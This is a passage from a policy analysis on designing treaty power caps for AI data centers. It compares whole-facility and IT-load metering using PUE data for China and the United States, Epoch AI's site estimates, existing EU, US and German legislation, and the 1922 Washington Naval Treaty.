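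A fleet average also hides differences between a company's sites. Google could have one campus at 1.06 and another at 1.15 and still report 1.09. If each campus's facility cap were based on that average, the campus at 1.15 would exceed its cap unless it ran less equipment than planned.

*Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) covers a much broader group and reports a worldwide average of 1.52 from 644 answers. The average for the respondents' largest data centers was 1.45, and 23% of respondents worked in a data center below 1.3. New sites often reach 1.3 or lower where the climate and design allow it.

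The survey average counts a small server building as much as a huge campus. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports a lower average of 1.36 when sites are weighted in proportion to their size. A 1,000 MW cap would allow 658 MW of IT load at the survey average and 735 MW at the weighted average. The weighted average suits a treaty better because a treaty would limit megawatts, not the number of buildings, but both averages describe older and smaller sites than the campuses a cap would target.

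Uptime also provides the only comparison of the two regions from a single survey. Dietrich and Donnellan (2025), in *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size*, found that 78% of the Chinese data centers in their sample had PUEs below 1.5, compared with roughly half in North America, which appears to be a large Chinese lead.

Much of the Chinese sites' lead comes from being newer and larger. About 70% of them were ten years old or younger, compared with well under half of the North American sites. Among these younger sites, three-quarters in China and two-thirds in North America had a PUE below 1.5, and about a third in each region were below 1.3. The Chinese sites also tended to be large, and large sites did better in every region.

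The Chinese sample is small, too. Among Chinese sites 11 to 20 years old, 57% had a PUE below 1.3, a better result than at China's newer sites, which makes little engineering sense. The reported shares of 57% and 71% would fit four and five sites out of seven. Judge, who used the same survey, acknowledges that it had comparatively few Chinese responses. He also puts the share of China's younger sites below 1.5 at 84%, while Dietrich and Donnellan put it at three-quarters. The survey is decent evidence that China's data centers are newer, but a drafter can't use it to compare Horinger with Abilene.

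### Which country the cap favors

The answer depends on which pair of figures one compares. Smith and colleagues at Berkeley estimate that the American averages in 2024 were 1.45 for all sites and 1.145 for sites with AI equipment.

| Comparison | Chinese PUE | American PUE | IT load, China and US | Favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data centers | 1.42 | 1.45 | 704 and 690 MW | China, by 2% |
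| Ultra-large Chinese sites and large American companies | 1.34 | 1.09–1.15 | 746 and 870–917 MW | US, by 17–23% |
| New Chinese hub sites at the limit and American AI sites | 1.2 | 1.145 | 833 and 873 MW | US, by 5% |
| New Chinese hub sites at the limit and rented American space | 1.2 | 1.35 | 833 and 741 MW | China, by 12.5% |
| Lowest Chinese claim and Google's fleet | 1.04 | 1.09 | 962 and 917 MW | China, by 5% |

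The first row is the fairest comparison of the two countries as a whole, and it shows a gap of only 14 MW. If the American average is falling steadily toward the 1.36 that Smith and colleagues expect for 2030, it would have been about 1.435 in mid-2025, the date of the Chinese figure, and the gap would be half as large.

Differences within each country are much larger than the difference between the two. In China, the Qinghai site, with a PUE of 1.16, could run 116 MW more IT load than an ultra-large site at the average of 1.34, and about 300 MW more than an old air-cooled site at 1.8. In the United States, a site at Google's average could run 176 MW more than typical rented space. A site's builder, age and cooling therefore indicate its PUE much better than its country does.

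The second row is an exception because its gap of 124–171 MW is about as large as the differences within each country. But that row compares a Chinese average for a whole category, including ordinary cloud computing and half-filled halls, with figures from four American companies that have worked for many years to reduce their overhead. An average for all very large American sites, including rented space, would be higher than 1.15.

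A treaty that assigned Chinese sites one PUE and American sites another would also write into law a difference that the evidence doesn't support. Donnellan and colleagues advise against using PUE to compare a few different facilities, much as ISO/IEC does, and recommend it for tracking a single site over time or trends in large samples.

A cap that applied at every moment would make the comparison harder still, because the Chinese PUE limit of 1.2 is an annual figure, while Epoch's 1.2 for American hyperscalers is an assumed peak. If a Chinese hub site averaged 1.2 but reached 1.3 on summer afternoons, the cap would limit it to 769 MW of IT load in those hours. An American site that peaked at 1.2 could still run 833 MW, although both sites are documented as having a PUE of 1.2. Horinger's cool climate lowers its annual figure, but its summers are warm enough for the peak to matter.

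中华网 puts average industrial electricity prices at 0.2–0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour in China's western hubs and 0.6–1.0 yuan in the east, so western operators save relatively little money by making their cooling more efficient. Under a facility cap, more efficient cooling would also free up power for accelerators, which are worth far more than the electricity. Today's ratios at those sites may therefore not last long once a cap is in force.

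### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

Epoch's database is the most convenient source for a negotiator who wants to compare sites in the two countries, and its figures for facility power are easy to misread as measurements. The group estimates IT power first. Its analysts find a data center through news, permits or satellite images, identify the cooling equipment outside the buildings, and count the units and their fans. A statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products then gives the capacity of each unit:

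IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The "cooling overhead" in the first formula corrects for heat from power equipment and lighting, which the cooling units must also remove. When Epoch knows how many chips a site has, it uses a more reliable method, multiplying that number by the server power per chip and by 1.14 to account for IT equipment outside the AI servers.

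The cooling method can be accurate. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At Fairwater in Wisconsin, its analysts at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings are even harder to estimate, because they have no obvious cooling fans outside and the model doesn't cover them.

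Where Epoch had another estimate to compare with, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. That is encouraging, but it isn't an independent test, because Epoch had also used the reference data to tune the model. Epoch's further analysis suggests that an IT power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Abilene, estimated at 824 MW, that means a range of 589 to 1,154 MW.

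Even if Epoch AI's estimates of IT power were perfect, its data could not be used to work out a site's PUE. Epoch calculates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 or 1.4, so dividing the facility figure by the IT figure only returns the assumed multiplier. According to Epoch, the 99 sites in its database have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. The ratio between those totals, 1.30, reflects the mix of owners and whatever site evidence Epoch had, and is not a measured average. If the ratio in Epoch's data were higher at SpaceXAI's sites than at Amazon's, the most likely reason would be that Epoch had assumed a higher multiplier for SpaceXAI.

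Epoch's assumptions about peak PUE are reasonable, but they could easily be off by 0.1. Epoch based them partly on Google's 1.09, the 1.35 for rented space and an Uptime average of 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW. The default of 1.4 is slightly below the Uptime average, even though a peak PUE should be higher than an annual average. Analysts can count chillers in a satellite image, but they can't see how much electricity the chillers draw on a hot afternoon. Determining the actual peak PUE requires metering both the whole facility and its IT load.

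Epoch AI's figures also differ in which boundary they use. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) explains that the database tracked total facility power at launch, and puts the typical ratio of facility power to IT power at 1.3. By November 2026, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) ranked sites by IT power. A "1 GW data center" in the earlier material could have about 770 MW of IT load, while one in the later ranking has 1,000 MW. A treaty annex that mixed figures from the two sources would contain an error as large as the difference between the two boundaries.

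### Sites that would exceed the cap today

A 1,000 MW facility cap would already restrict some American campuses. The next table uses Epoch AI's latest IT power estimates for three of them and its estimate for Huawei's Horinger site from *Huawei Horinger* (2026). An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 at its peak 8-bit speed.

| Site | IT power | Facility power at a ratio of 1.2 | Facility power at a ratio of 1.4 | H100-equivalents per MW of IT power |
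|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 MW | 1,495 MW | 1,744 MW | 1,184 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,244 MW | 1,452 MW | 789 |
| Stargate, Abilene | 824 MW | 989 MW | 1,154 MW | 1,237 |
| Huawei, Horinger | 170 MW | 204 MW | 238 MW | 476 |

If these estimates are right, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have too much equipment to run at full power under the cap, whichever ratio applies. Abilene would comply at a ratio of 1.2 but not at 1.4. The threshold is 1,000 ÷ 824 = 1.21, so raising the ratio from 1.2 by a few hundredths would put the operator in breach of the law, and Epoch has to assume the ratio. Under an IT-load cap of 1,000 MW, Abilene would clearly comply, and the other two would still be over the limit.

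These figures are capacities, and Epoch says that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Colossus 2 might therefore average from about 900 to 1,400 MW of facility power, and a cap on the annual average might not restrict it. Abilene would average at most about 920 MW and would comply at either ratio.

Horinger would stay well below the 1,000 MW cap. Epoch tracked the site's growth partly by checking for signs that its cooling-tower fans were moving. It estimates that IT power there grew from 42 MW in June 2025 to 170 MW in August 2026, and projects 351 MW for early 2028. Even at a PUE of 1.4, that would be only 491 MW of facility power. Microsoft plans about 2,263 MW of IT power at Mount Pleasant by then, but at the company's average PUE the cap would allow at most 870 MW. A 1,000 MW cap on each site would severely restrict American companies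 but not Huawei at Horinger, whether it applied to facility power or IT power. Chinese negotiators would have little reason to object to it, and American ones would probably ask for a limit on each country's total instead.

The chips make a larger difference than the metering boundary. By Epoch's estimates, Colossus 2, which runs mainly on Nvidia chips, has about 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt of IT power as Horinger, which uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Under the same facility cap, a site with a PUE of 1.2 has 17% more IT power than one with a PUE of 1.4. With a cap of 1,000 MW, an Nvidia site with a PUE of 1.4 could run the equivalent of about 846,000 H100s, and a Huawei site with a PUE of 1.2 about 397,000.

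## Choosing between a whole-facility cap and an IT-load cap

A facility cap is easier to enforce, while an IT-load cap limits computing more equally across sites. Which matters more depends on the purpose of the cap and on how much access the parties will give inspectors.

### The case for metering the whole facility

A facility meter is hard to evade from inside the site because any accelerator that draws power raises the reading, whichever circuit feeds it. Under an IT-load cap, an operator could connect extra racks to a circuit labeled as cooling. At the 1,000 MW site from the earlier examples, another 10 MW on a cooling circuit would run about 80 GB200 racks, or 5,800 accelerators. The apparent PUE would rise only from 1.15 to 1.16, an increase that a warm summer could also cause.

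An operator under a facility cap could instead try to hide a generator, but a gas turbine is much harder to conceal than a relabeled cable because it needs fuel and gives off exhaust and noise.

The facility boundary also needs few meters. A site may have one or a few grid connections and perhaps a dozen generators, while metering every accelerator rack at its input would take at least 6,700 meters at the example site. An IT-load cap could instead be metered at the distribution output, which would take far fewer meters, but the readings would include some cable losses and any cooling equipment on those circuits.

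Inspectors who meter power at the grid connection can compare their readings with the utility's bills. This check depends on the utility's independence, and China's main grid companies are state-owned, so an American inspector would have reason to give their records less weight. The records would still have some value, because falsifying them would require a second organization to keep its accounts consistent with the false readings for years.

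The parties may care even more about access. An inspector can read a meter at the site's edge without seeing the computing halls. Meters close to the racks could reveal how the operator divides its equipment among jobs, and frequent readings could show how power use rises and falls during a training run. Putting the meters in separate electrical rooms and reporting only hourly averages removes much of this problem, but not all of it, because somebody still has to check that the cables leaving those rooms are the only ones feeding the racks.

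Finally, a facility cap rewards efficient cooling, because the operator can use the power it saves for more computing. Critics of the facility boundary see this as its central defect, since the treaty was supposed to limit computing. At the example site, lowering the PUE from 1.15 to 1.04 would free 92 MW for IT equipment, increasing IT power by 11%.

That growth has a limit, though, because a facility cap of 1,000 MW can never allow more than 1,000 MW of IT load, however good the cooling becomes. If a treaty needs only a ceiling on computing, and not equal allowances, its drafters can therefore cap whole-facility power and assume a very efficient site. To keep the IT load at or below 870 MW at any site with a PUE of 1.04 or more, they would set the facility cap at 870 × 1.04, or about 905 MW. A site with a PUE of 1.35 could then run only about 670 MW of IT load, and its government would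 probably object.

### The case for metering the IT load

An IT-load cap excludes cooling and most electrical losses, so it tracks computing more closely than a whole-facility cap does. The match is still inexact because server fans count toward the cap, which leaves liquid-cooled sites with an advantage, and because chips differ greatly in how much computing they do per watt.

That last difference isn't a very good reason to reject IT metering, though defenders of the facility boundary sometimes cite it. A facility cap has the same problem with chips and adds the difference in PUE. In the earlier comparison of cooling systems, switching to an IT-load cap cut the advantage of the liquid-cooled site without chillers from 31% to 15%. That reduction in error is worthwhile if the extra inspection is affordable.

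An IT-load cap also avoids penalizing hot sites, because it allows the same IT load in any climate. Under a facility cap, a site with a high peak PUE has to run less IT load on summer afternoons than one in a mild climate.

A facility cap's penalty on hot sites is easier to justify for a company planning a new campus, which can build somewhere cooler, than for an existing campus or a country whose whole territory is hot. For new liquid-cooled sites with dry coolers, simulations by Zhang and colleagues implied a gap of at most 11% in annual IT load. A drafter could accept a penalty of that size or correct for it with site-specific allowances.

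A facility cap can also discourage cooling needed for safety or comfort. On a very hot afternoon, an operator under a facility cap has to choose between computing and cooling. The operator can slow the chips or, less cautiously, let the halls and offices get warmer or switch off spare cooling units that were running in case another failed. Operators have strong reasons to protect expensive chips, but less reason to keep nearby staff comfortable. An IT-load cap removes this choice because cooling doesn't count toward it.

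Spare equipment can increase electricity use even when nothing fails, since pumps and power converters that share a load often run less efficiently than they would at full load. In the explanation of its energy bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), the German government notes that many older data centers must keep such reserves, especially in critical infrastructure. A whole-facility cap would leave these data centers less electricity for computing.

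An IT-load cap doesn't count cooling, so it weakens the incentive to save electricity. With 1,000 MW of IT load, a site with a PUE of 1.35 draws 200 MW more than one with a PUE of 1.15. That is 1.75 million MWh a year, or about $88 million at an assumed price of $50 per MWh. Saving that money is a reason to improve the cooling, but a 1,000 MW facility cap would give the operator a stronger one, because the same improvement in PUE would make room for another 129 MW of accelerators. If the extra electricity is itself a problem, the treaty needs a separate rule for it.

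### Counting only the accelerators

An accelerator-only cap would remove even more of the differences between sites because it would exclude the power used by fans, network links and power supplies. It would also exempt ordinary computing, so companies that run email, online shops and bank accounts on conventional servers would not need to worry about an AI treaty.

Accelerators are hard to define. Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910C are easy to classify, but other chips combine functions. AMD's MI300A puts ordinary processor cores and accelerator cores in one package, and recent Intel server processors contain circuits for the matrix multiplication that AI depends on. Some of Nvidia's network switches add up numbers passing between accelerators, a task the accelerators would otherwise do. Memory is also hard to classify. In today's accelerators, much of it sits in the same package as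 the computing circuits, and a manufacturer that moved it elsewhere on the board would lower the metered power without changing the work.

A definition based on performance would lead to fewer arguments about names, but chip designers would aim just below the threshold, as Nvidia did after the United States restricted exports of fast AI chips to China in 2022. It sold versions there called the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips to stay within the rules. A list of named chips would avoid that problem only until a new chip came out that wasn't on the list.

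A more basic objection to an accelerator-only cap is that inspectors have to know which accelerators a site contains. Once they know the models and the number of each, they can calculate the site's maximum computing speed without measuring power. Power readings would still show how hard the chips were working, but a limit in operations per second would fit the purpose better than a limit in megawatts. An accelerator-only power cap therefore requires nearly as much access as a chip count and is less precise.

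### How the purpose decides

If a government wants to protect the grid, its cap should count all the power a site draws from the grid, including office use and electrical losses, because a megawatt used for cooling loads a transformer as much as a megawatt used by chips. The cap would exclude on-site generation unless the site might suddenly need the grid to replace it. A cap intended to reduce emissions should also count power from on-site gas turbines.

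An IT-load cap fits better if the aim is to limit computing, because a whole-facility cap also counts electricity used for cooling, so the amount of computing it allows varies with weather and building design. The case for a whole-facility cap then rests on enforcement, which can still be reason enough to choose it. Two rival governments might accept meters at the site boundary but not inside it, and a whole-facility cap that inspectors can check is more useful than an IT-load cap that they can't.

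Some governments will want both caps, since neither one alone can protect the grid and limit computing well. Suppose a local grid can supply 1,000 MW and a treaty allows 870 MW of IT load. A site with a PUE of 1.15 would draw about 1,000 MW if it used its whole treaty allowance, which the grid could supply. At a PUE of 1.35 it would draw 1,174 MW, so the grid operator needs its own limit, and the site will have to run less computing than the treaty permits.

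### What existing laws and bills count

Existing texts on data centers use both boundaries, sometimes in the same document. They all set thresholds above which an operator has to report, pay or stop building, rather than caps on power, but a drafter can still learn from their wording.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires data centers to report their energy use every year. In the U.S. Senate, Bernie Sanders's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, 2026), would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes certain safeguards. Another Senate bill, the *Clean Cloud Act of 2025* (S. 1475), would charge fees for the emissions from data centers' electricity. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 sets efficiency and reporting rules. Table.Media's *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der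 Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026) prints the act beside an early draft of the amendments that the German government now proposes.

| Text | Operative words or translation | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | "installed information technology power demand of at least 500 kW" | IT |
| US moratorium bill | "maximum rated power capacity or total peak power load" above 20 MW | not specified |
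| Clean Cloud Act, sites covered | "more than 100 kilowatts of installed information technology nameplate power" | IT |
| Clean Cloud Act, basis of the fee | total electricity consumed by the site | facility |
| German act in force | non-redundant nominal electrical connection load of 300 kW or more | facility |
| German bill, sites covered | electrical power of the installed information technology of 500 kW or more | IT |
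| German bill, waste-heat duties | nominal total energy input of more than 1 MW | facility |

The EU threshold is based on installed demand, which the regulation defines as the sum of the "nominal power demand" of the network equipment, servers and storage in the computer rooms. An inspector could check these ratings from an inventory, without a meter. If the figure can't be determined, the operator may report the highest IT load that the building's power and cooling systems can support. For a hall built to support 100 MW of IT load but half filled with servers, the operator would report 50 MW by the first method and 100 MW by the second. For a cap, the second figure would be useful because it shows how far the operator could expand.

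A site over the threshold must report both total energy and IT energy. The European Commission requires sites to measure IT energy at the UPS (category 1 of the PUE standard), which slightly overstates the power that reaches the equipment. Sites without a UPS can measure at the distribution units or at "a measurement point that data centres will specify". That flexibility does little harm in a reporting scheme, but under a cap it would let the operator choose where its IT load is measured.

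The moratorium bill's 20 MW clause is ambiguous about whose capacity or load must exceed the threshold. The grammar points to the whole site, since the subject of the definition is "all the buildings, equipment, structures, and other stationary items". On that reading, a site reaches the threshold at 17.4 MW of IT load if its PUE is 1.15, and at 14.8 MW if its PUE is 1.35. An operator's lawyer could argue that the threshold is 20 MW of IT load at either PUE, but the wording gives that argument little support.

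The term "rated capacity" is also ambiguous. Suppose a site has two 15 MW power feeds, either of which could run everything if the other failed. Its rated capacity could be 15 MW or 30 MW. Germany's current law avoids this problem with the words "nicht redundant" (non-redundant), which exclude the spare feed. Bitkom (2024), the German digital industry association, interprets the phrase as the sum of the maximum power needed for operation. A treaty that refers to capacity should also specify that it means non-redundant capacity.

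For the largest AI sites, the ambiguity in the U.S. Senate's moratorium bill hardly matters, because another clause covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", whatever its power draw. The 20 MW test covers other large sites if they can deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack or use liquid cooling. These criteria are a clever way to describe AI equipment without defining an accelerator, but operators could avoid them. An H100 server draws up to 10.2 kW, so an operator could spread air-cooled servers over racks wired for less than 20 kW. The bill's export controls start with practically all products that contain integrated circuits, then narrow the rule to hardware for AI data centers and large-scale AI.

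The bill has a campus rule worth borrowing, which combines adjacent sites that the same company owns, operates or controls. But the EU regulation has the operator of each data center on a campus report separately. If a treaty copied the EU approach, three neighboring data centers of 900 MW each could all comply with a cap of 1,000 MW.

The Clean Cloud Act uses both boundaries. The rating of the IT equipment determines which sites the bill covers, and the fee depends on all the electricity they use. Charging for all electricity fits the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's description of the bill as an emissions standard, because power for a chiller causes the same emissions as power for a server. If two sites on the same grid had the same IT load but PUEs of 1.15 and 1.35, the fee for the less efficient site would be 17% higher, while an IT-load cap would count the two as equal.

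The U.S. Senate's Clean Cloud bill also contains a check on operators' reports. The owner reports the site's total consumption and how much of it came from generators behind the utility's meter, while the utility reports what it supplied. If the 1,000 MW site ran at full power all year with 100 MW from its own turbines, the owner would report 8.76 million MWh in total and 0.88 million from the turbines, and the utility should report 7.88 million. Comparing the reports can reveal that an owner misreported grid power, but not that the owner left a generator's output out of both the total and the generator figure.

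The Senate version of the Clean Cloud Act, from April 2025, is still with the Environment and Public Works Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Clean Cloud Act of 2025*. Representative Steve Cohen introduced a House version, H.R. 6179, in November 2025, and it is also in committee, according to LegisTrack's *Clean Cloud Act of 2025*.

Germany is changing its boundary from the whole facility to IT load. The current act counts the connection load of the whole installation, including power distribution and cooling, and applies from 300 kW. The government's bill would apply from 500 kW of installed IT load, to match the EU's minimum. The German data center industry welcomes the change in a position paper (GDA, 2026).

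Changing the threshold from 300 kW of connection load to 500 kW of IT load raises it by more than two-thirds. At a PUE of 1.5, a connection load of 300 kW supports 200 kW of IT load, so the new threshold is 2.5 times the old one. Anyone who compares two caps by their numbers alone could similarly misjudge the difference between them.

Moving to the IT boundary has already produced a dispute over how to measure the 500 kW threshold. The internet industry association eco wants the government to clarify that it refers to the average power the equipment draws, not the maximum on its nameplate. Fifty air-cooled H100 servers reach the threshold at their rated 10.2 kW each, but it takes 81 at 6.2 kW, the average that Latif and colleagues measured during training. Counting nameplate power is stricter and easier to inspect, while counting measured power is closer to real use. A treaty has to specify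 which one counts, since the difference in this example is larger than most differences in PUE.

The German bill also departs from the international ISO/IEC standard on waste heat. The standard includes the electricity a site uses to export its waste heat in the PUE, but the bill would exclude any equipment that serves only to make that heat usable, such as a heat pump that raises its temperature. Otherwise, a site would look less efficient for warming nearby homes.

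The bill reached parliament in September 2026 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Bundesregierung legt Reform des Energieeffizienzgesetzes vor*, 2026) and had its first reading on the night of September 24–25 (*Bitkom zur Novelle des Energieeffizienzgesetzes*, 2026). Environmental groups and the industry were split ahead of a committee hearing in October (Oder, *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz*, 2026). On October 23, *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* (Burtscher, 2026) still treated the changes as plans and accused the government of giving in to large technology companies. The 300 kW definition was therefore still law at that point.

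Even the stricter German act isn't a precedent for a cap, because its opening provisions state that the national energy targets don't limit the consumption of individual companies or households.

### A precedent from naval arms control

The Washington Naval Treaty is a precedent for a cap that leaves out a burden imposed by geography. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed it in February 1922 to stop a race to build battleships. It limited ships by displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. A new battleship could have a "standard displacement" of at most 35,000 tons.

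The treaty defined that as the weight of the complete ship, with its crew, ammunition and stores, "but without fuel or reserve feed water on board". Reserve feed water is the spare fresh water for a steamship's boilers. Naval historians usually explain the exclusion of fuel by saying that British and American ships had to carry more of it than those of a navy that operated mainly in the Mediterranean, because Britain had to defend an empire spread across several oceans and the United States might have to fight across the Pacific.

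Suppose one navy needed 7,000 tons of fuel and water per ship and another needed 3,000. If the treaty's 35,000-ton limit had included fuel and water, the first navy would have had 28,000 tons left for the hull, engines, guns and armor, and the second 32,000, or 14% more. The treaty excluded them, so both had the full 35,000. An IT-load cap similarly excludes cooling, so a data center in a hot climate can use as much power for computing as one in a cool climate under the same cap.

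The case for leaving cooling out of a power cap is stronger in one respect than the case for leaving fuel out of warship limits, because fuel gave a ship more range, which is a military advantage, while a chiller in Phoenix gives its owner no advantage over a company with a site in a colder place. The case is weaker in another respect, because a company can build its next data center somewhere cooler, while Britain couldn't shorten the distances between the parts of its empire.

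The exclusion was also less complete for ships than it would be for data centers. Larger fuel tanks need a larger hull, and the hull counted, so the exclusion didn't cover everything a ship needed for long range. An IT-load cap would exclude the whole cooling plant, apart from fans and pumps inside the racks.

The comparison is least helpful for measurement. A ship's standard displacement is nearly fixed, and naval architects can calculate it from the ship's plans. The division of electricity between servers and cooling changes every hour, so an IT-load cap needs continuous metering. The 1922 treaty had no inspectors, and governments declared the tonnage of their own ships. Italy's Zara-class cruisers each exceeded its 10,000-ton cruiser limit by more than 1,000 tons.

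## Adjusting a facility cap for site conditions

Drafters can keep the meter at the site's edge and still correct for hot weather or older cooling by giving each site its own cap. They choose a target, the IT load that every site should be able to run, and multiply it by a ratio:

facility cap = target IT load × ratio

A site gets exactly the target if the ratio equals its actual PUE. The ratio can come from the site's own measurements, a table of reference values, or negotiation.

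### Correcting with the measured PUE

Suppose the target is 800 MW and a site measures a PUE of 1.35. Its facility cap would be 800 × 1.35 = 1,080 MW. But with the PUE written out as a ratio, the rule becomes:

facility power ≤ 800 MW × (facility power ÷ IT load)

Facility power cancels out, leaving IT load ≤ 800 MW. The adjusted cap is equivalent to an IT-load cap, and it needs the same IT meters because calculating PUE requires measuring IT load.

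The PUE terms no longer cancel if the treaty sets the cap using last year's PUE. A site that improves its PUE from 1.35 to 1.20 keeps its 1,080 MW cap for a year, so it can run 900 MW of IT load. The cap then drops to 960 MW, which limits the IT load to 800 MW again.

Operators might then waste electricity on purpose to raise the next year's cap. A full site would gain almost nothing, because it would have to reduce its IT load during the wasteful year. Under a cap of 960 MW, it could run 738 MW of IT load at a PUE of 1.30, then 867 MW the next year under the higher cap at a PUE of 1.20. The average is about 800 MW, which it could have run in both years without the waste. A half-empty site can waste power without reducing its IT load. If it runs 400 MW of IT load and wastes 80 MW on cooling, its PUE rises from 1.20 to 1.40, at a cost of about $35 million a year at $50 per MWh. Its next cap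 is 1,120 MW, enough for 933 MW of IT load once the site is full and efficient. A treaty that uses past PUEs should therefore ignore readings from sites that are still filling up.

### Reference PUE

A reference PUE avoids the IT meters because the ratio comes from a table in the treaty. With the same 800 MW target, a site in a cool climate with a reference of 1.15 gets a cap of 920 MW, and a site in a hot climate with a reference of 1.35 gets 1,080 MW. Both can run 800 MW of IT load if their actual PUEs match the table. When they don't, the IT load changes in proportion:

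possible IT load = target × reference PUE ÷ actual PUE

If the hot site improves its PUE to 1.20, it can run 1,080 ÷ 1.20 = 900 MW of IT load. The extra 100 MW is enough for about 58,000 accelerators in GB200 racks.

One can defend this as a fair reward, since the operator paid for the better cooling and the grid carries no more load than before. But the usual case for efficiency assumes that the IT load stays the same. The European Commission's draft data center rating scheme, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), says that improving a PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 can cut a site's electricity use by 25%. Under a facility cap, the operator would more likely keep drawing the same power and run a third more IT load. That is a loophole if the treaty's purpose is to limit computing, because a rival government gains nothing from the other side's better cooling.

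Efficiency also gains a site the most IT load where the reference PUE is highest. At a PUE of 1.04, the lowest that Chinese sites report, the hot site could run 1,038 MW of IT load and the cool site 885 MW. A company planning a campus would look for a location in the 1.35 category where it could build a facility with a much lower PUE.

The remedy is to base the reference on what an efficient new site can achieve in each climate, not on the average of existing sites. In the liquid cooling simulations described earlier, even the worst combination of climate and water temperature had an annual PUE of about 1.19. If the hot-climate reference were 1.19, the facility cap would be 952 MW, and a site with a PUE of 1.04 could run at most 915 MW of IT load. An old site at 1.35 could run only 705 MW, so its government would probably demand a separate, temporary reference for existing buildings.

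### How often to revise the reference

Frequent revision of the reference closes the loophole, but it also removes the reward and can force operators to switch off equipment they bought legally. If the treaty lowered the hot site's reference from 1.35 to 1.20, the cap would fall to 960 MW and the operator would have to shut down 100 MW of IT load. If the treaty revised the reference only every ten years, the site could exceed the target through several generations of chips.

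Three years seems a reasonable interval between reductions, with the next one announced at the start so that operators can plan their purchases. According to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), the July 2026 draft of the EU rating scheme similarly requires a review by the end of 2028 and every three years after that. A treaty would also need an earlier revision whenever an operator replaces the cooling plant. In the Berkeley estimates, the average PUE of American AI sites falls by only about 0.01 between 2024 and 2030, but a single renovation can lower one site's PUE by 0.15.

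### References for hot afternoons

For a cap that applies at every moment, the drafters could use a peak PUE as the reference, but that would allow too much IT load in cooler weather. With a peak reference of 1.40, the cap would be 1,120 MW. When the site's PUE fell to 1.15, it could run 974 MW of IT load, 174 MW more than the 800 MW target.

The reference could instead vary with the weather. Suppose it is 1.15 up to 25 °C and rises evenly to 1.40 at 40 °C. In an hour at 34 °C, it would be 1.30 and the cap would be 1,040 MW. Inspectors could take the temperature from a public weather station, which the operator doesn't control. Sites with evaporative cooling would need a formula based on wet-bulb temperature. The method still needs no IT meters, but the drafters would have to agree on the curve.

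### A ratio for each country, or two limits

Negotiators may prefer one ratio per country because it avoids arguments about individual sites. If they chose 1.34 for China, the average of its ultra-large sites, and 1.15 for the United States, an estimate for Amazon and Microsoft, the caps would be 1,072 MW and 920 MW. A new Chinese site at a PUE of 1.2 could then run 893 MW of IT load, while rented American space at 1.35 could run 681 MW. The adjustment would widen the Chinese site's advantage from 12.5% under equal facility caps to 31%.

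A national ratio makes more sense for a limit on a country's total power, where errors at individual sites partly cancel out. Even then, a government could gain by moving its AI computing into its most efficient buildings.

A double limit sets one maximum for facility power and another for the IT load. With limits of 1,080 MW and 800 MW, the hot site could not run more than 800 MW of IT load however much it improved its cooling. This needs IT meters too, but the facility meter limits how much IT load a cheating operator could hide. An operator at a true PUE of 1.20 who hid racks on a cooling circuit could run at most 900 MW of IT load in total. Lowering the facility limit to 960 MW would leave no room for hidden racks.

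| Rule | Facility cap for the hot site | IT load at PUE 1.35 | IT load at PUE 1.20 | Permanent IT meters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same facility cap everywhere | 1,000 MW | 741 MW | 833 MW | no |
| Current measured PUE | 1,080 MW, then 960 MW | 800 MW | 800 MW | yes |
| Reference PUE of 1.35 | 1,080 MW | 800 MW | 900 MW | no |
| Country ratio of 1.15 | 920 MW | 681 MW | 767 MW | no |
| Double limit | 1,080 MW | 800 MW | 800 MW | yes |

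### The EU rating scheme

The European Union decided against a climate adjustment when it designed its energy label for data centers. The European Commission's March 2026 draft, *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), sorts sites into seven classes by measured PUE. The last column converts the classes into IT load.

| Class | PUE | IT load under a 1,000 MW facility cap |
|---|---|---|
| A | up to 1.15 | 870 MW or more |
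| B | above 1.15, up to 1.25 | 800–870 MW |
| C | above 1.25, up to 1.35 | 741–800 MW |
| D | above 1.35, up to 1.5 | 667–741 MW |
| E | above 1.5, up to 1.7 | 588–667 MW |
| F | above 1.7, up to 1.9 | 526–588 MW |
| G | above 1.9 | below 526 MW |

In the draft, the label shows the site's cooling degree days, and a separate document explains how climate affects PUE, but neither changes the site's class. The Commission adopted the final version, *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), on September 21, 2026. The European Parliament and Council then had two months to examine it (Mereu, *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*, 2026). CCIA, a technology industry association, complains in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026) that the scheme applies the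 same criteria in Finland and southern Spain, and that the climate document still has no effect on the rating.

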